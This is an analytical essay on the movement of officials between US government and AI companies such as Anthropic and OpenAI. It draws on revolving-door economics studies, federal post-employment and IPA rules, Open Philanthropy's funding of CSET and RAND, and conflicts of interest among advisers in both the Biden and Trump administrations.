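A lab can gain from hiring a former official who did it no favours in office. The official knows how agencies make decisions and who has the final say, and former colleagues may still take the official's calls. Economists have measured the value of such knowledge and contacts by studying lobbyists and government contractors. Their results suggest that the contacts of Biden's AI officials lost much of their value in January 2025, shortly before Anthropic began hiring those officials.

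### What contacts and knowledge are worth

Well-connected lobbyists may also be more able than others, which makes it hard to tell whether clients are paying for connections or ability. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) addressed this by measuring how the revenue of lobbyists who had been congressional staff changed when the politician they had worked for left Congress. The departure reduces the contact's power without changing the lobbyist's skill or knowledge.

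The data cover lobbying firms from 1998 to 2008 in half-year periods. Leaving out a control for experience, the model is:

*R* = *α* + *βP* + *γ* + *ε*

*R* is the logarithm of the lobbyist's revenue, and *P* is the number of the lobbyist's former employers still in Congress. The term *α* is fixed for each lobbyist and accounts for the lobbyist's ability, while *γ* accounts for changes in demand that affect all lobbyists from the same party and chamber. The remaining variation is *ε*. The coefficient *β* measures how much each former employer still in Congress adds to *R*.

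Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office, or about $182,000 a year for the median lobbyist in the study. Revenue did not decline before the senator left, and it was still 20 percent lower three years afterwards. The loss was 36 percent if the senator had served on the Finance Committee and 31 percent if the senator had served on the Appropriations Committee. Lobbyists whose senator had sat on neither committee had no statistically detectable loss. The Senate results come from only 88 lobbyists whose senator left, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

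These lobbyists still kept about three quarters of their revenue on average. Some of that probably came from other contacts, which the study did not measure, and some from knowledge of how Congress works. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues note that former agency staff may depend more on expertise than former congressional aides do, and most of the officials who joined AI labs came from agencies or the White House.

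In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi compared the value of lobbyists' contacts and expertise, using records of about 37,000 federal lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They counted lobbyists as connected to politicians whose campaigns they had donated to, and as specialists if they worked on a narrow range of issues. Lobbying firms earned 8 to 10 percent more from a client when their team included a lobbyist with a relevant connection, but only 3 to 5 percent more when it included a relevant specialist. When politicians changed committees, the lobbyists connected to them tended to take up the new committee's subjects, as one would expect if they were selling their relationships with those politicians.

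Republican lobbyists also earned up to 30 percent more than Democratic ones when Republicans controlled the White House and Congress. But politicians did listen to specialists from the other party, who made up about 26 percent of the specialists connected to a given politician, compared with about 17 percent among generalists. A former Biden official who understands chip exports could therefore still get a hearing from Republicans.

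Both studies measure what clients paid for, and clients may overestimate what a lobbyist can do. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) measures what companies received. Emery and Faccio traced the careers of 420,153 people in top posts at 12,869 companies between 2000 and 2018, and identified those who had worked at any of 187 federal agencies. After a company appointed someone who had left an agency within the previous two years, its yearly chance of winning a contract from that agency was 74 to 87 percent higher than it had been three or more years before the appointment. A company that started with a 10 percent chance would then have a 17 to 19 percent chance. Companies that appointed someone who had left government earlier saw no such increase.

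Emery and Faccio found no systematic evidence that officials had traded contracts for jobs. Companies were 75 percent more likely to win a contract in the year before they appointed a former official, but the increase could not be linked to presidential appointees, who had the most power to grant favours. It may also have arisen because companies hired officials to help carry out contracts they had just won.

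The hires seemed to cost the government money. After appointing a former official, companies were more than twice as likely to renegotiate a contract, and the resulting price increases were 24 percent larger. This happened mostly with simple contracts, where unforeseen difficulties are a less convincing reason for a higher price. In *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions* (2025), Emery and Faccio put the total cost at nearly $30 billion over the period.

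Emery and Faccio's results are descriptive, and cause and effect are hard to separate. Companies appointed more former officials from an agency around the time that the agency tightened its rules on them. A company that expects more business with an agency also has a reason both to hire from it and to bid for its contracts. Their checks suggest that growth alone doesn't explain the results, but can't rule out every change in a company's relationship with one agency. The labs are in a similar position, since they began hiring many officials just as Washington was becoming an important customer and a possible regulator.

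### What the Biden officials had left to offer

An official loses more contacts when the president changes than when one senator retires. Kelly, Buchanan and Chhabra lost nearly all their senior contacts in the White House and the departments at once, because those colleagues left government too. January 2025 was a poor time to hire them if the labs mainly wanted access to the executive branch.

The former officials' other assets lasted longer. Career staff stayed on in many agencies, and some of Kelly's former colleagues, including Christiano, still worked at the testing centre. Chhabra knew how the government builds a case for controlling chip exports, and that knowledge did not depend on who was president. His testimony to a subcommittee of the Republican-controlled Senate in December 2025 fits the finding that politicians will listen to specialists from the other party, though one hearing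 is weak evidence of his influence.

A former official's party ties can also hurt the company that hires them. The two lobbying studies showed that lobbyists earned less after losing a contact, but neither tested whether an administration would punish a company for employing its opponents. The Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic raised that possibility.

### What the law allows after departure

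A former official may join an AI company the day after leaving government. Federal law mainly limits whom the official may then contact on the company's behalf. These rules are in section 207 of the federal criminal code, and the table gives the main limits for the executive branch.

| Length | Who it covers | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | All former officials | Contacting the government about a matter with specific parties that they worked on personally and substantially |
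| Two years | All former officials | Contacting the government about a matter with specific parties that was under their responsibility in their last year |
| One year | Senior officials | Contacting their former department or agency to seek action on any matter |
| Two years | The most senior, such as Cabinet secretaries | Contacting their former department or agency, or senior appointees anywhere in the executive branch, to seek action on any matter |
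| One year | Officials who took part in certain trade or treaty negotiations | Using protected information to represent or advise anyone about those negotiations |

The first four limits apply only when a former official communicates with the government, or appears before it, on someone else's behalf and with the intent to influence it. They do not stop the official from advising the new employer in private. Only the limit on trade and treaty negotiations also covers advice.

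A former official can make a "communication" without meeting anyone or signing anything. The federal ethics regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, gives the example of a former employee who writes an unsigned report for a client, knowing that the client will submit it to her old agency. If she expects the agency to recognise the report as hers, she is communicating with it. Helping the client without wanting the agency to know would normally count as permitted behind-the-scenes assistance. A former official can therefore tell a lab which office will decide a question and which arguments are likely to work, as long as someone else contacts that office.

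Congress accepted this gap for practical reasons. IDA, a research institute that works for the Defense Department, lists three: officials need to find work after they leave, the government needs to recruit talented people, and it benefits from what former employees know. A total ban on working for affected companies would be especially harmful in AI, because few people outside the labs can test an advanced model.

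Kelly reached the testing centre's agreement with Anthropic, and that agreement is probably a matter with specific parties. If so, she is permanently barred from contacting the government about it for Anthropic, but she may advise colleagues who do. Chhabra was probably senior enough to be barred from contacting his former agency for one year, until January 2026. That limit would not have stopped him from testifying to Congress or contacting the Pentagon. Driscoll probably faces a similar one-year limit on contacting his old department for OpenAI.

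Biden had asked more of his own appointees. His ethics order lengthened the cooling-off period for those who joined lobbying firms and banned for one year "shadow lobbying", in which a former official advises lobbyists without contacting the government. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to The Hill's *Trump axes Biden-era ethics order, lobbying restrictions* (2025). He had issued his own ethics pledge in his first term but did not do so this time, and watchdog groups urged him to issue one, according to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog groups press Trump to reimpose ethics executive order*.

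Trump revoked the order just as Biden's appointees were entering the job market. Their signed promises might still have bound them in principle, but the new administration would have had to enforce an order it had cancelled. The revocation removed the main federal rule against the kind of private advice that companies could want from these officials.

### Anthropic's hires and the Trump White House

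Anthropic's hires from the Biden administration caused irritation within months. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, citing one unnamed person, reported that officials at a White House meeting had complained about the company employing Kelly and Chhabra. The Information, citing two people, reported that the hires had "aggravated" members of the Trump administration working on AI.

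Officials at the same meeting also complained about Anthropic's policy positions. The company was opposing the moratorium on state AI laws, and one of its advisers had criticised an agreement to send American AI technology to the Gulf states. The administration might have resented these positions even if Anthropic had employed no Democrats. Or the hires might have made officials less willing to believe that the company's objections were sincere.

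In June 2025, after months of looking for a Republican to fill its top government relations job, Anthropic was close to hiring one, The Information reported. It instead promoted Sarah Heck, an employee who had worked in the Obama administration. Clark said the company was hiring someone else to report to Heck and serve as its main contact in Washington, but would not say which party that person belonged to. If Anthropic had cared only about pleasing the White House, it would probably have hired the Republican.

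Despite the bad feeling, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic its $200 million agreement in July 2025. That month Amodei also met Trump at an AI and energy summit in Pennsylvania, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025). The award followed Kelly's and Chhabra's moves, as Emery and Faccio's results would predict. But Trump's appointees ran the Pentagon when it made the award, so the two officials' old contacts are not an obvious explanation. The award also suggests that employing former Biden officials was not enough to shut a company out.

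Anthropic appointed Liddell, who worked in Trump's first White House, to its board on February 13, 2026. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said that his experience in governance and technology suited the role, according to the Washington Examiner. She would have had reason to say this even if Anthropic also wanted his contacts. The appointment did not prevent Trump from ordering agencies to stop using the company's technology two weeks later.

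### The Pentagon's designation and the courts

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems. The dispute began when the company asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions.

Critics soon linked the dispute to the political backgrounds of Anthropic's staff. The Daily Wire's *Are Biden-Era AI Ties Behind Pentagon Showdown In Trump's War Department* pointed out that Chhabra was on a team involved in the Pentagon negotiations. Fox News' *Anthropic's political footprint emerges after Trump blacklisting* listed other employees with Democratic backgrounds, including a communications official who had worked for Biden's campaign and administration. Neither article shows that the Pentagon would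 have accepted Anthropic's terms from a Republican negotiator. The hires may have made a settlement harder, but the two sides also had a concrete disagreement over terms.

Anthropic filed two federal lawsuits in March 2026 alleging unlawful retaliation, according to The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job*. In August a federal court in California found that one designation of the company as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for its speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation by the Pentagon under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals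 court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The California court attributed the government's action to what Anthropic had said, while the appeals majority accepted a reason based on the company's control over its product. Neither explanation depends on where Anthropic's employees used to work.

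Anthropic's relations with the administration improved for a time in the spring. In April, Clark said that the company was talking with the administration about Mythos. The Daily Beast suggested that the improvement might be partly due to Anthropic's reported hiring of Harrison Fields, a former Trump aide. Fields may have made the conversations easier, but a more likely reason is Mythos itself, whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials. Axios reported that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, helped reopen contact after Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, raised concerns about what the model could do to the financial sector.

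### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Relations had improved, but a more serious clash followed. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials* (2026) reports that the restriction applied to foreign nationals. Anthropic nevertheless took the models offline for everyone, perhaps because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. The models returned on July 1.

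Officials cited security, and the concern was real. Amazon had told Bessent it was worried about the safety of Anthropic's models, Axios reported. But personal relations also played a part. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) described the controls as a "blunt instrument" that officials had used in haste, and attributed this partly to personality clashes and partly to a government struggling to keep up with the technology. According to one of Axios' sources, some saw Bessent as more reasonable than Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had publicly expressed disdain for Anthropic. The episode also restored the standing of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter imposing the controls. Colleagues had earlier criticised him for straying from the administration's message.

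Former officials' contacts would have been most useful to Anthropic at this point. But the three employees Axios named for the first meeting with the Commerce Department were senior technical staff: Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini. The company also had meetings scheduled with the CIA and with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Former officials may have helped arrange or prepare for these meetings, which the law would generally have allowed. But the choice of technical staff suggests that the Commerce Department mainly wanted answers about the models, which officials could get without already knowing anyone at Anthropic.

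### The comparison with OpenAI

OpenAI had more former Biden officials than Anthropic but had less trouble with the Trump administration. It initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). This was a constraint, but there is no public sign that OpenAI faced a government-wide ban or a supply-chain designation.

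| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Former Biden officials in the August 2026 tracker | 14 | 22 |
| Main fields of its best-known Biden-era hires | AI safety, chip exports | Defence, chip subsidies, economics |
| Position on state AI laws in 2025 | Opposed the moratorium | Sought federal preemption |
| Order to agencies to stop using its technology | February 2026 | None known |
| Supply-chain designation | Yes | None known |
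| Government action on new models in mid-2026 | Forced a 19-day withdrawal | Requested a limited initial release |

The comparison is fairly good evidence against two simple theories. If the number of former Biden officials at a lab determined how the Trump administration treated it, OpenAI should have fared worse than Anthropic. If former officials reliably protected their employers whoever was in power, Anthropic should have fared better than it did. But Anthropic might have fared better or worse without its former officials, and there is no way to observe which.

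OpenAI's experience suggests that employing Biden officials was not enough to provoke the administration. We can't tell whether the hires made Anthropic's policy disputes worse, because no lab took the same positions on state laws and military use without employing Biden officials. Anthropic and OpenAI differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of hiring.

The kind of official may matter more than the number. Kelly, Buchanan and Chhabra had helped make the AI policies that Trump's officials were trying to undo, and all three became associated with Anthropic. OpenAI's Biden-era hires included Mulligan and Chatterji, whose work on defence and economics was less controversial. This would explain why 14 people at Anthropic attracted more criticism than 22 at OpenAI. The administration may also have objected to Anthropic's policies first and then found people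 in the company who seemed to represent them.

Political donations and personal relations could also have affected how either company was treated. Axios' reporting shows that Anthropic's treatment depended heavily on whether it was dealing with Bessent, Hegseth or Lutnick. A company whose executives get on well with such people may be less likely to need a former official to speak for it.

Later hires from the Trump administration explain little of the difference. Ball, Lind and Driscoll all joined OpenAI after Anthropic's models had returned, so they could not have caused OpenAI's better treatment in February or June. Anthropic appointed Liddell, and reportedly hired Fields, before the export controls. Anthropic had worse relations with the White House and seems to have hired Trump's former aides earlier than OpenAI did, as one would expect if bad relations were a reason for hiring them.

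### Hiring for a later administration

The Revolving Door Project's theory is that the labs are hiring with a future Democratic administration in mind, so the problem of timing doesn't apply to it. The theory is plausible because lobbying revenue shows that connections to a party became more valuable again when that party regained power. Hiring dozens of people would also be a small expense for companies whose business could depend on a future president's decisions.

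But contacts and knowledge become less useful over time, and a Democratic president could take office in January 2029 at the earliest, four years after most of these officials left. Emery and Faccio found no gain in contracts when companies appointed people who had been out of government for more than two years. Their result doesn't directly cover someone hired straight from government and kept for four years, but it suggests that agency experience loses value over time. The officials' political ties may last longer, because their former colleagues could return to more senior posts. Some of the labs' own employees could also return to government, and would then be making policy that affects their former employer.

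The theory is also hard to test before power changes hands, because nearly any hire from the party out of power fits it, even one made purely for expertise. Anthropic may have promoted Heck with a future Democratic administration in mind, or it may simply have preferred an employee it already knew.

Kelly, Chhabra and Lind all have new jobs that draw on knowledge a lab would find useful even if they had no friends in the White House. But a person hired for expertise could later become the company's link to a friendlier administration.

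## From AI companies and donor-funded institutes into government

Biden's AI officials joined the labs after they had finished making policy, but someone who enters government from an AI company, or from an institute that depends on funding from an investor in one, may then write part of a policy. Critics of Biden's AI policy point mainly to people from research institutes funded by Open Philanthropy, a large foundation. Trump's leading AI advisers came from venture capital firms and an AI data company.

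### How an IPA appointment works

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets outside organisations lend employees to federal agencies. The process has seven main steps:

1. The lender must be a state, local or tribal government, a university, a federally funded research centre or a certain kind of nonprofit. The list in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* does not include companies.
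2. The employee must have held a career position with the lender for at least 90 days.
3. The lender, the agency and the employee sign a written agreement on duties, pay and conflicts of interest. They don't need approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel office.
4. The lender normally remains the employer. The act also allows a temporary federal appointment, but Cusick (2006), in *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary*, a memo to federal ethics officials, wrote that agencies almost always use loans, known as details.
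5. The lender keeps paying the salary, and the agency may reimburse all, some or none of it, according to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*.
6. The agency and the lender can settle by agreement who supervises the work, under the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*.
7. The loan lasts up to two years, and the parties can extend it for two more. Either organisation can end it at any time, and it ends automatically if the lender stops employing the person.

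The lender has some power over a borrowed official because it could recall someone whose work displeased it. Federal law normally forbids outsiders to pay officials for their government work. According to Cusick, the Justice Department's lawyers advised that IPA loans are an exception because the act allows the lender to pay.

Employees on loan to the government must follow the same criminal conflict-of-interest law as other officials. Without a waiver, they cannot work on a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect the finances of the institution that lent them. A professor on leave may still work on a general rule that affects the university only as one of many institutions. The law also does not treat the interests of the lending institution's donors, or of companies those donors have invested in, as the employee's own.

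Cruz complained that these appointments lack transparency, and a federal audit supports him. *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), by Congress's watchdog agency, GAO, found that OPM did not know how often agencies used the act. The auditors recommended that OPM collect complete data, but OPM disagreed. At the four agencies they examined, borrowed employees made up less than 1 percent of the civilian workforce in any year. Those agencies mostly found people through existing professional relationships rather than advertising. Recruiting this way finds specialists quickly, but it also lets one well-placed official bring in colleagues.

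### Matheny, Buchanan and Georgetown's CSET

Jason Matheny directed the intelligence agencies' research organisation before becoming the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019. He then held senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. Documents that the Washington Examiner obtained through a freedom of information request show that he used the act to hire Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's work on cybersecurity and AI, to help write AI policy.

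The newspaper's case for a conflict of interest rests on CSET's funding. CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Open Philanthropy's main donors were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021.

Despite those financial links, Open Philanthropy did not pay for Buchanan's work in the White House. Georgetown paid his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month. According to CSET, his project there had also started with money from a different donor, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. He was already teaching at Georgetown when CSET opened, and had published a book on cybersecurity in 2017.

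The grant dates don't fit a plan to help Anthropic either. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* dates the founding grant of $55 million to January 2019, about two years before Anthropic existed. The foundation added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, for a total slightly above the Examiner's figure. The August grant came after Matheny had left for the White House.

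Open Philanthropy said in 2019 that it had backed him because it considered him "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and believed he already broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible at a given cost. It also worried that regulating AI could be premature and harmful, and hoped CSET would be cautious about drawing regulators' attention. This was the foundation's own account of its motives, but a funder using grants to get strict rules would have had little reason to warn against premature regulation.

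Open Philanthropy had ties to Anthropic beyond Moskovitz's investment. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grant for the foundation, later sat on Anthropic's board until May 2024. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. These ties gave the people making grants reasons besides money to care how Anthropic fared, but they do not show that anyone gave Matheny or Buchanan instructions.

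Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff" and had broken no law or ethics rule. He also said that Congress had passed the act to bring technical academics into government, and that Trump had used it to hire AI experts too. The monthly reimbursements support his account of whom he worked for, but they can't show whose advice he took.

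### Buchanan's part in the chip controls

The Examiner links Buchanan to Anthropic's interests through chip export policy. It cites Semafor's description of him as "one of the key architects" of the Biden administration's restrictions. It also reports that Anthropic urged Trump to keep the export controls, and that Trump rescinded the rule.

This account conflates two measures. Trump kept the October 2022 controls on sales to China, though he later loosened them. He withdrew the January 2025 diffusion rule, which Anthropic had asked him to keep with some changes.

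The case that Anthropic influenced the 2022 chip controls looks weak when they are considered separately from the other measures. The company was less than two years old and had not publicly campaigned for them. Two CSET researchers, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, had argued in 2020, before Anthropic existed, for keeping China dependent on democracies for advanced chips. CSET's people may well have carried that idea into government, but that would be influence by a donor-funded institute, not by Anthropic.

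The diffusion rule matched part of what Anthropic wanted. Buchanan was the White House's special adviser on AI when the administration issued the rule, so he may have helped shape it. The Examiner doesn't establish what he did on it, or whether Anthropic's views affected his.

### The fellowships and Cruz's July letters

Open Philanthropy also paid for less senior specialists to work in Washington. In 2022 it placed the first 15 members of its Technology Policy Fellowship in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, where they worked on AI or biosecurity. It was also the first funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that runs a similar programme with placements of one or two years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy described Horizon's purpose as creating a supply of public servants who understand technology. Matheny sat on Horizon's board.

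Politico drew wide attention to the fellowships in October 2023. According to Fortune's (2023) summary, Politico found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows across Congress, agencies and think tanks, and that critics feared the fellows' focus on long-term risks would distract Congress. Open Philanthropy had published the names of its first fellows and described their placements, although Fortune called this influence covert. Outsiders would have had more trouble finding out what the fellows did in those positions.

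Few fellows seem to have treated the programme as a route to a company job. All those who had completed Horizon's fellowship stayed in policy or public service, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. But Founders Pledge was encouraging donations to Horizon, and "policy" could include a policy job at an AI company.

Cruz wrote to four agencies about IPA appointments in July 2024. In his letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he relied on a New York Post report that Moskovitz was paying for AI fellows at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. He also cited Politico's reporting that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had used the IPA to fund associates' jobs in the White House science office. Unlike Buchanan's appointment, these were reported cases of private money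 paying for people inside government.

These cases don't support Cruz's charge that technology companies were shaping policy from the inside, because Moskovitz and Schmidt were individual donors and neither ran a frontier AI company. In his press release, Cruz also asked whether the administration was using the act to hire "Big Tech AI employees". A company can't lend its staff under the act, but an employee could resign, work for an eligible nonprofit for 90 days and then enter government.

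Cruz's better examples were people who had worked at the labs themselves. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI, and Tantum Collins, a member of the National Security Council staff, had spent five years at Google DeepMind. Collins had helped lead the group that updated the government's list of critical technologies. In his letter, Cruz did not identify a decision in which either man had favoured his old employer.

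Cruz asked Raimondo for each borrowed employee's title, office, duties and written agreement. He suspected that outside fellows had carried out much of Biden's order, and those records could show whether they had. Little more than a dozen AI fellows, some of them in Congress or think tanks, could not have completed over 100 government tasks alone. But even one could have considerably influenced a technical rule if nobody else in the office understood the subject.

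### RAND's part in Executive Order 14110

The best-documented outside influence on Biden's order came from RAND, the research organisation Matheny joined as chief executive in 2022. Days before Biden signed the order, Matheny acknowledged that RAND had helped the White House draft it. Politico later reported that Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, and his colleagues had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4, which contained the reporting duty for large models. A RAND spokesperson described RAND's work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

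Both descriptions could be accurate, since an outside expert can make a recommendation by sending draft text. The White House still had to decide what to use. Comparing RAND's drafts with the signed order would show how much of the wording survived, but not what officials would have written without the drafts.

In September 2024 Cruz asked Matheny to explain RAND's role, in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Cruz argued that the order contained all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023. But Biden signed the order less than six weeks after that testimony, and Alstott may already have known what was in the draft when he testified. The match is evidence that Alstott and the White House agreed, but it does not show who persuaded whom.

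RAND also had personal and financial ties to the labs. Matheny served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-person body with the power to choose part of the company's board. Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND, was on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Cruz wrote as though Matheny were still a trustee, but Matheny had probably left by then, since VentureBeat had reported that his term would end on December 31, 2023. He was still on the trust when RAND helped with the order.

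Matheny's two roles are a more serious conflict than anything known about Buchanan. He led an organisation that was drafting rules for AI developers, and he also helped to oversee one of them. He could have felt loyal to Anthropic even though its trustees had no financial stake in the company and their job was to hold it to its public mission, not to raise its profits. However, Anthropic also had to comply with the reporting duty, and the order did not create a licensing system that could have kept rivals out.

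Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risks, according to Cruz. It let Matheny decide how to spend $10.5 million of its gifts. Muehlhauser, then on Anthropic's board, had recommended that gift. The arrangement gave Open Philanthropy less control over individual projects but tied the money closely to Matheny. RAND as a whole depended only modestly on the $16 million, which is under 5 percent of the annual revenue of more than $350 million that ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future* reports. CSET, which got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy, had much more to lose by displeasing it.

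Cruz also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", which is wrong because its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. The letter combined the questions about RAND with a long complaint about social media censorship, which has little bearing on whether anyone wrote Section 4 for Anthropic's benefit.

### Trump's advisers from the technology industry

David Sacks had a more direct financial interest in AI than the Biden officials described above. He co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm, and entered the White House as a special government employee. Such employees may keep outside jobs but may work for the government no more than 130 days a year. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked him whether he had exceeded that limit. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* noted that he might not have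 exceeded it, because he divided his time between Washington and Silicon Valley.

The White House gave Sacks two ethics waivers in 2025, one for digital assets and one for AI. A waiver lets an official work on matters affecting a personal investment if the person who appointed the official decides the investment is too small to be likely to affect the official's integrity. Sacks and Craft said they had sold large parts of their holdings. But in November 2025, The New York Times reported that he still had stakes in at least 449 companies with ties to AI, and that his public filings didn't give the full value of those stakes. Sacks rejected the article's suggestion that he was using his post to benefit himself.

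Craft also kept investing, funding a $22 million round in July 2025 for Vultron, a startup that makes AI tools for federal contractors. According to Gizmodo, the announcement mentioned that Craft's co-founder, Sacks, was the White House's AI adviser. Vultron evidently thought the connection was good publicity, but there is no sign that Sacks helped the company win business.

Sriram Krishnan came to the White House from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and has campaigned against strict regulation. Axios described Sacks and Krishnan as key architects of the administration's AI agenda. Both worked on federal preemption of state AI laws, a policy that many of the firm's startups would probably have welcomed.

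Michael Kratsios was the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, then a managing director at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and sells services to the military. He returned to government in 2025 as head of the White House science office, which helped write the AI Action Plan. Scale had a clear interest in federal contracts, but the plan's main aims would have helped most of the industry.

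The ethics rules for people joining government from companies had also become weaker. Trump revoked the Biden ethics pledge, which had barred political appointees for two years from matters with specific parties that involved a former employer. The regulation that remained generally covers only an employer from the past year. Neither rule would have kept Kratsios or Krishnan from working on broad AI policy.

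| Official | Came from | Government work | Main tie to AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | CSET | White House technology policy, 2021–22 | CSET's main donor invested in Anthropic |
| Ben Buchanan | Georgetown and CSET | White House AI policy, until January 2025 | CSET's main donor invested in Anthropic |
| Tantum Collins | Google DeepMind | National Security Council staff | Former employee |
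| David Sacks | Craft Ventures | AI and crypto czar, 2025–26 | Personal investments, some kept under waivers |
| Sriram Krishnan | Andreessen Horowitz | White House AI adviser, 2025–26 | Former partner at an investor in AI startups |
| Michael Kratsios | Scale AI | Head of White House science office, from 2025 | Former executive |

The case for concern about personal gain is stronger against Sacks than against Buchanan, because a policy could raise the value of Sacks's own investments. His conflict was also easier to see, because the White House published his waivers, while the Examiner had to request the papers on Buchanan's appointment.

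It is harder to show that Sacks's investments changed policy. Trump had promised to cancel Biden's order a year before he chose Sacks, and probably chose him partly because they agreed. The administration moved towards reviewing frontier models after Sacks left his post in March 2026, as one would expect if he had been holding such a policy back. But alarm over Mythos began at about the same time and is another likely reason for the change.

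### Agreement without a bargain

People who have trained and worked together often agree without anyone paying them to. James Kwak, a law professor, called one version of this "cultural capture" in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's 2014 book. Writing about bank regulation before the 2008 financial crisis, he argued that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they identify with, know socially or respect for their status. A regulator may then sincerely adopt an industry's view for reasons that have little to do with the view's merits.

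The idea fits parts of both administrations. Politico described Matheny and Alstott as well-known effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many of Anthropic's early supporters and employees came from the same movement and shared its worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Sacks and Krishnan came from venture capital, where many people see regulation as a threat to startups. In either case, an official could have helped a company while believing that the policy was right.

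Cultural capture is also easy to allege and hard to disprove. Specialists in a small field nearly always know each other, and they may agree because the evidence is good. To show capture, a critic would need to find officials accepting an argument from their own circle that they would have rejected, or examined more carefully, from a stranger. Carpenter and Moss's definition also requires the industry to act with intent. A donor who sincerely fears AI and pays like-minded researchers doesn't meet that requirement, even if a company benefits.

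Donor-funded fellows may support a policy because the donor chose people who already supported it or because the fellowship changed their minds. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows support a reporting rule, compared with 40 of 100 other staff in similar jobs. If 75 of the fellows already supported the rule when the donor chose them, the fellowship accounts for a net gain of at most five supporters, and the donor's selection accounts for the other 35 people in the 40-person difference.

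The donor could still have changed policy a great deal. If the fellows filled 100 posts that ordinary staff would otherwise have held, the number of supporters in those posts doubled from 40 to 80, and almost none of that increase came from persuasion. Buchanan may be right that nobody told him what to think even if Cruz is also right that donors affected what government did. They disagree partly about whether it is improper to pay to place sincere people where they can advise officials.

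Researchers could measure both effects better than anyone has so far. They could compare what fellows wrote before and after receiving the money, or accepted fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. They would also need to know who would have done the work if a fellow had not. If an agency would otherwise have hired an equally worried expert, the fellowship saved it money but probably changed its policy little.

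### Whether Moskovitz's stake made his grantees Anthropic's agents

A grantee whose work happened to help a company in which the donor had invested was the donor's agent only if the donor wanted that help, the grantee knew or guessed this, and the prospect of money affected the grantee's conduct. Moskovitz's stake gives him a possible motive for wanting such help, but there is no public evidence that Matheny, Buchanan or the fellows knew or guessed that he wanted it, or that the prospect of money affected their conduct.

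The amounts also make a purely financial motive unlikely in the early years. Open Philanthropy had committed $63 million to CSET by the end of January 2021, most of it before Anthropic existed. Anthropic's whole first round raised $124 million from several investors, including Moskovitz, so a wish to protect his share probably doesn't explain grants that large. A financial motive is more plausible for later grants, because his stake grew to a reported $500 million.

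The most useful test cases are those in which a company's interests conflicted with the donor's beliefs. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded, supported a strict California safety bill through its lobbying arm. Anthropic opposed the bill at first and softened its position only after lawmakers amended the bill. At least one grantee was therefore willing to seek regulation that Anthropic didn't want.

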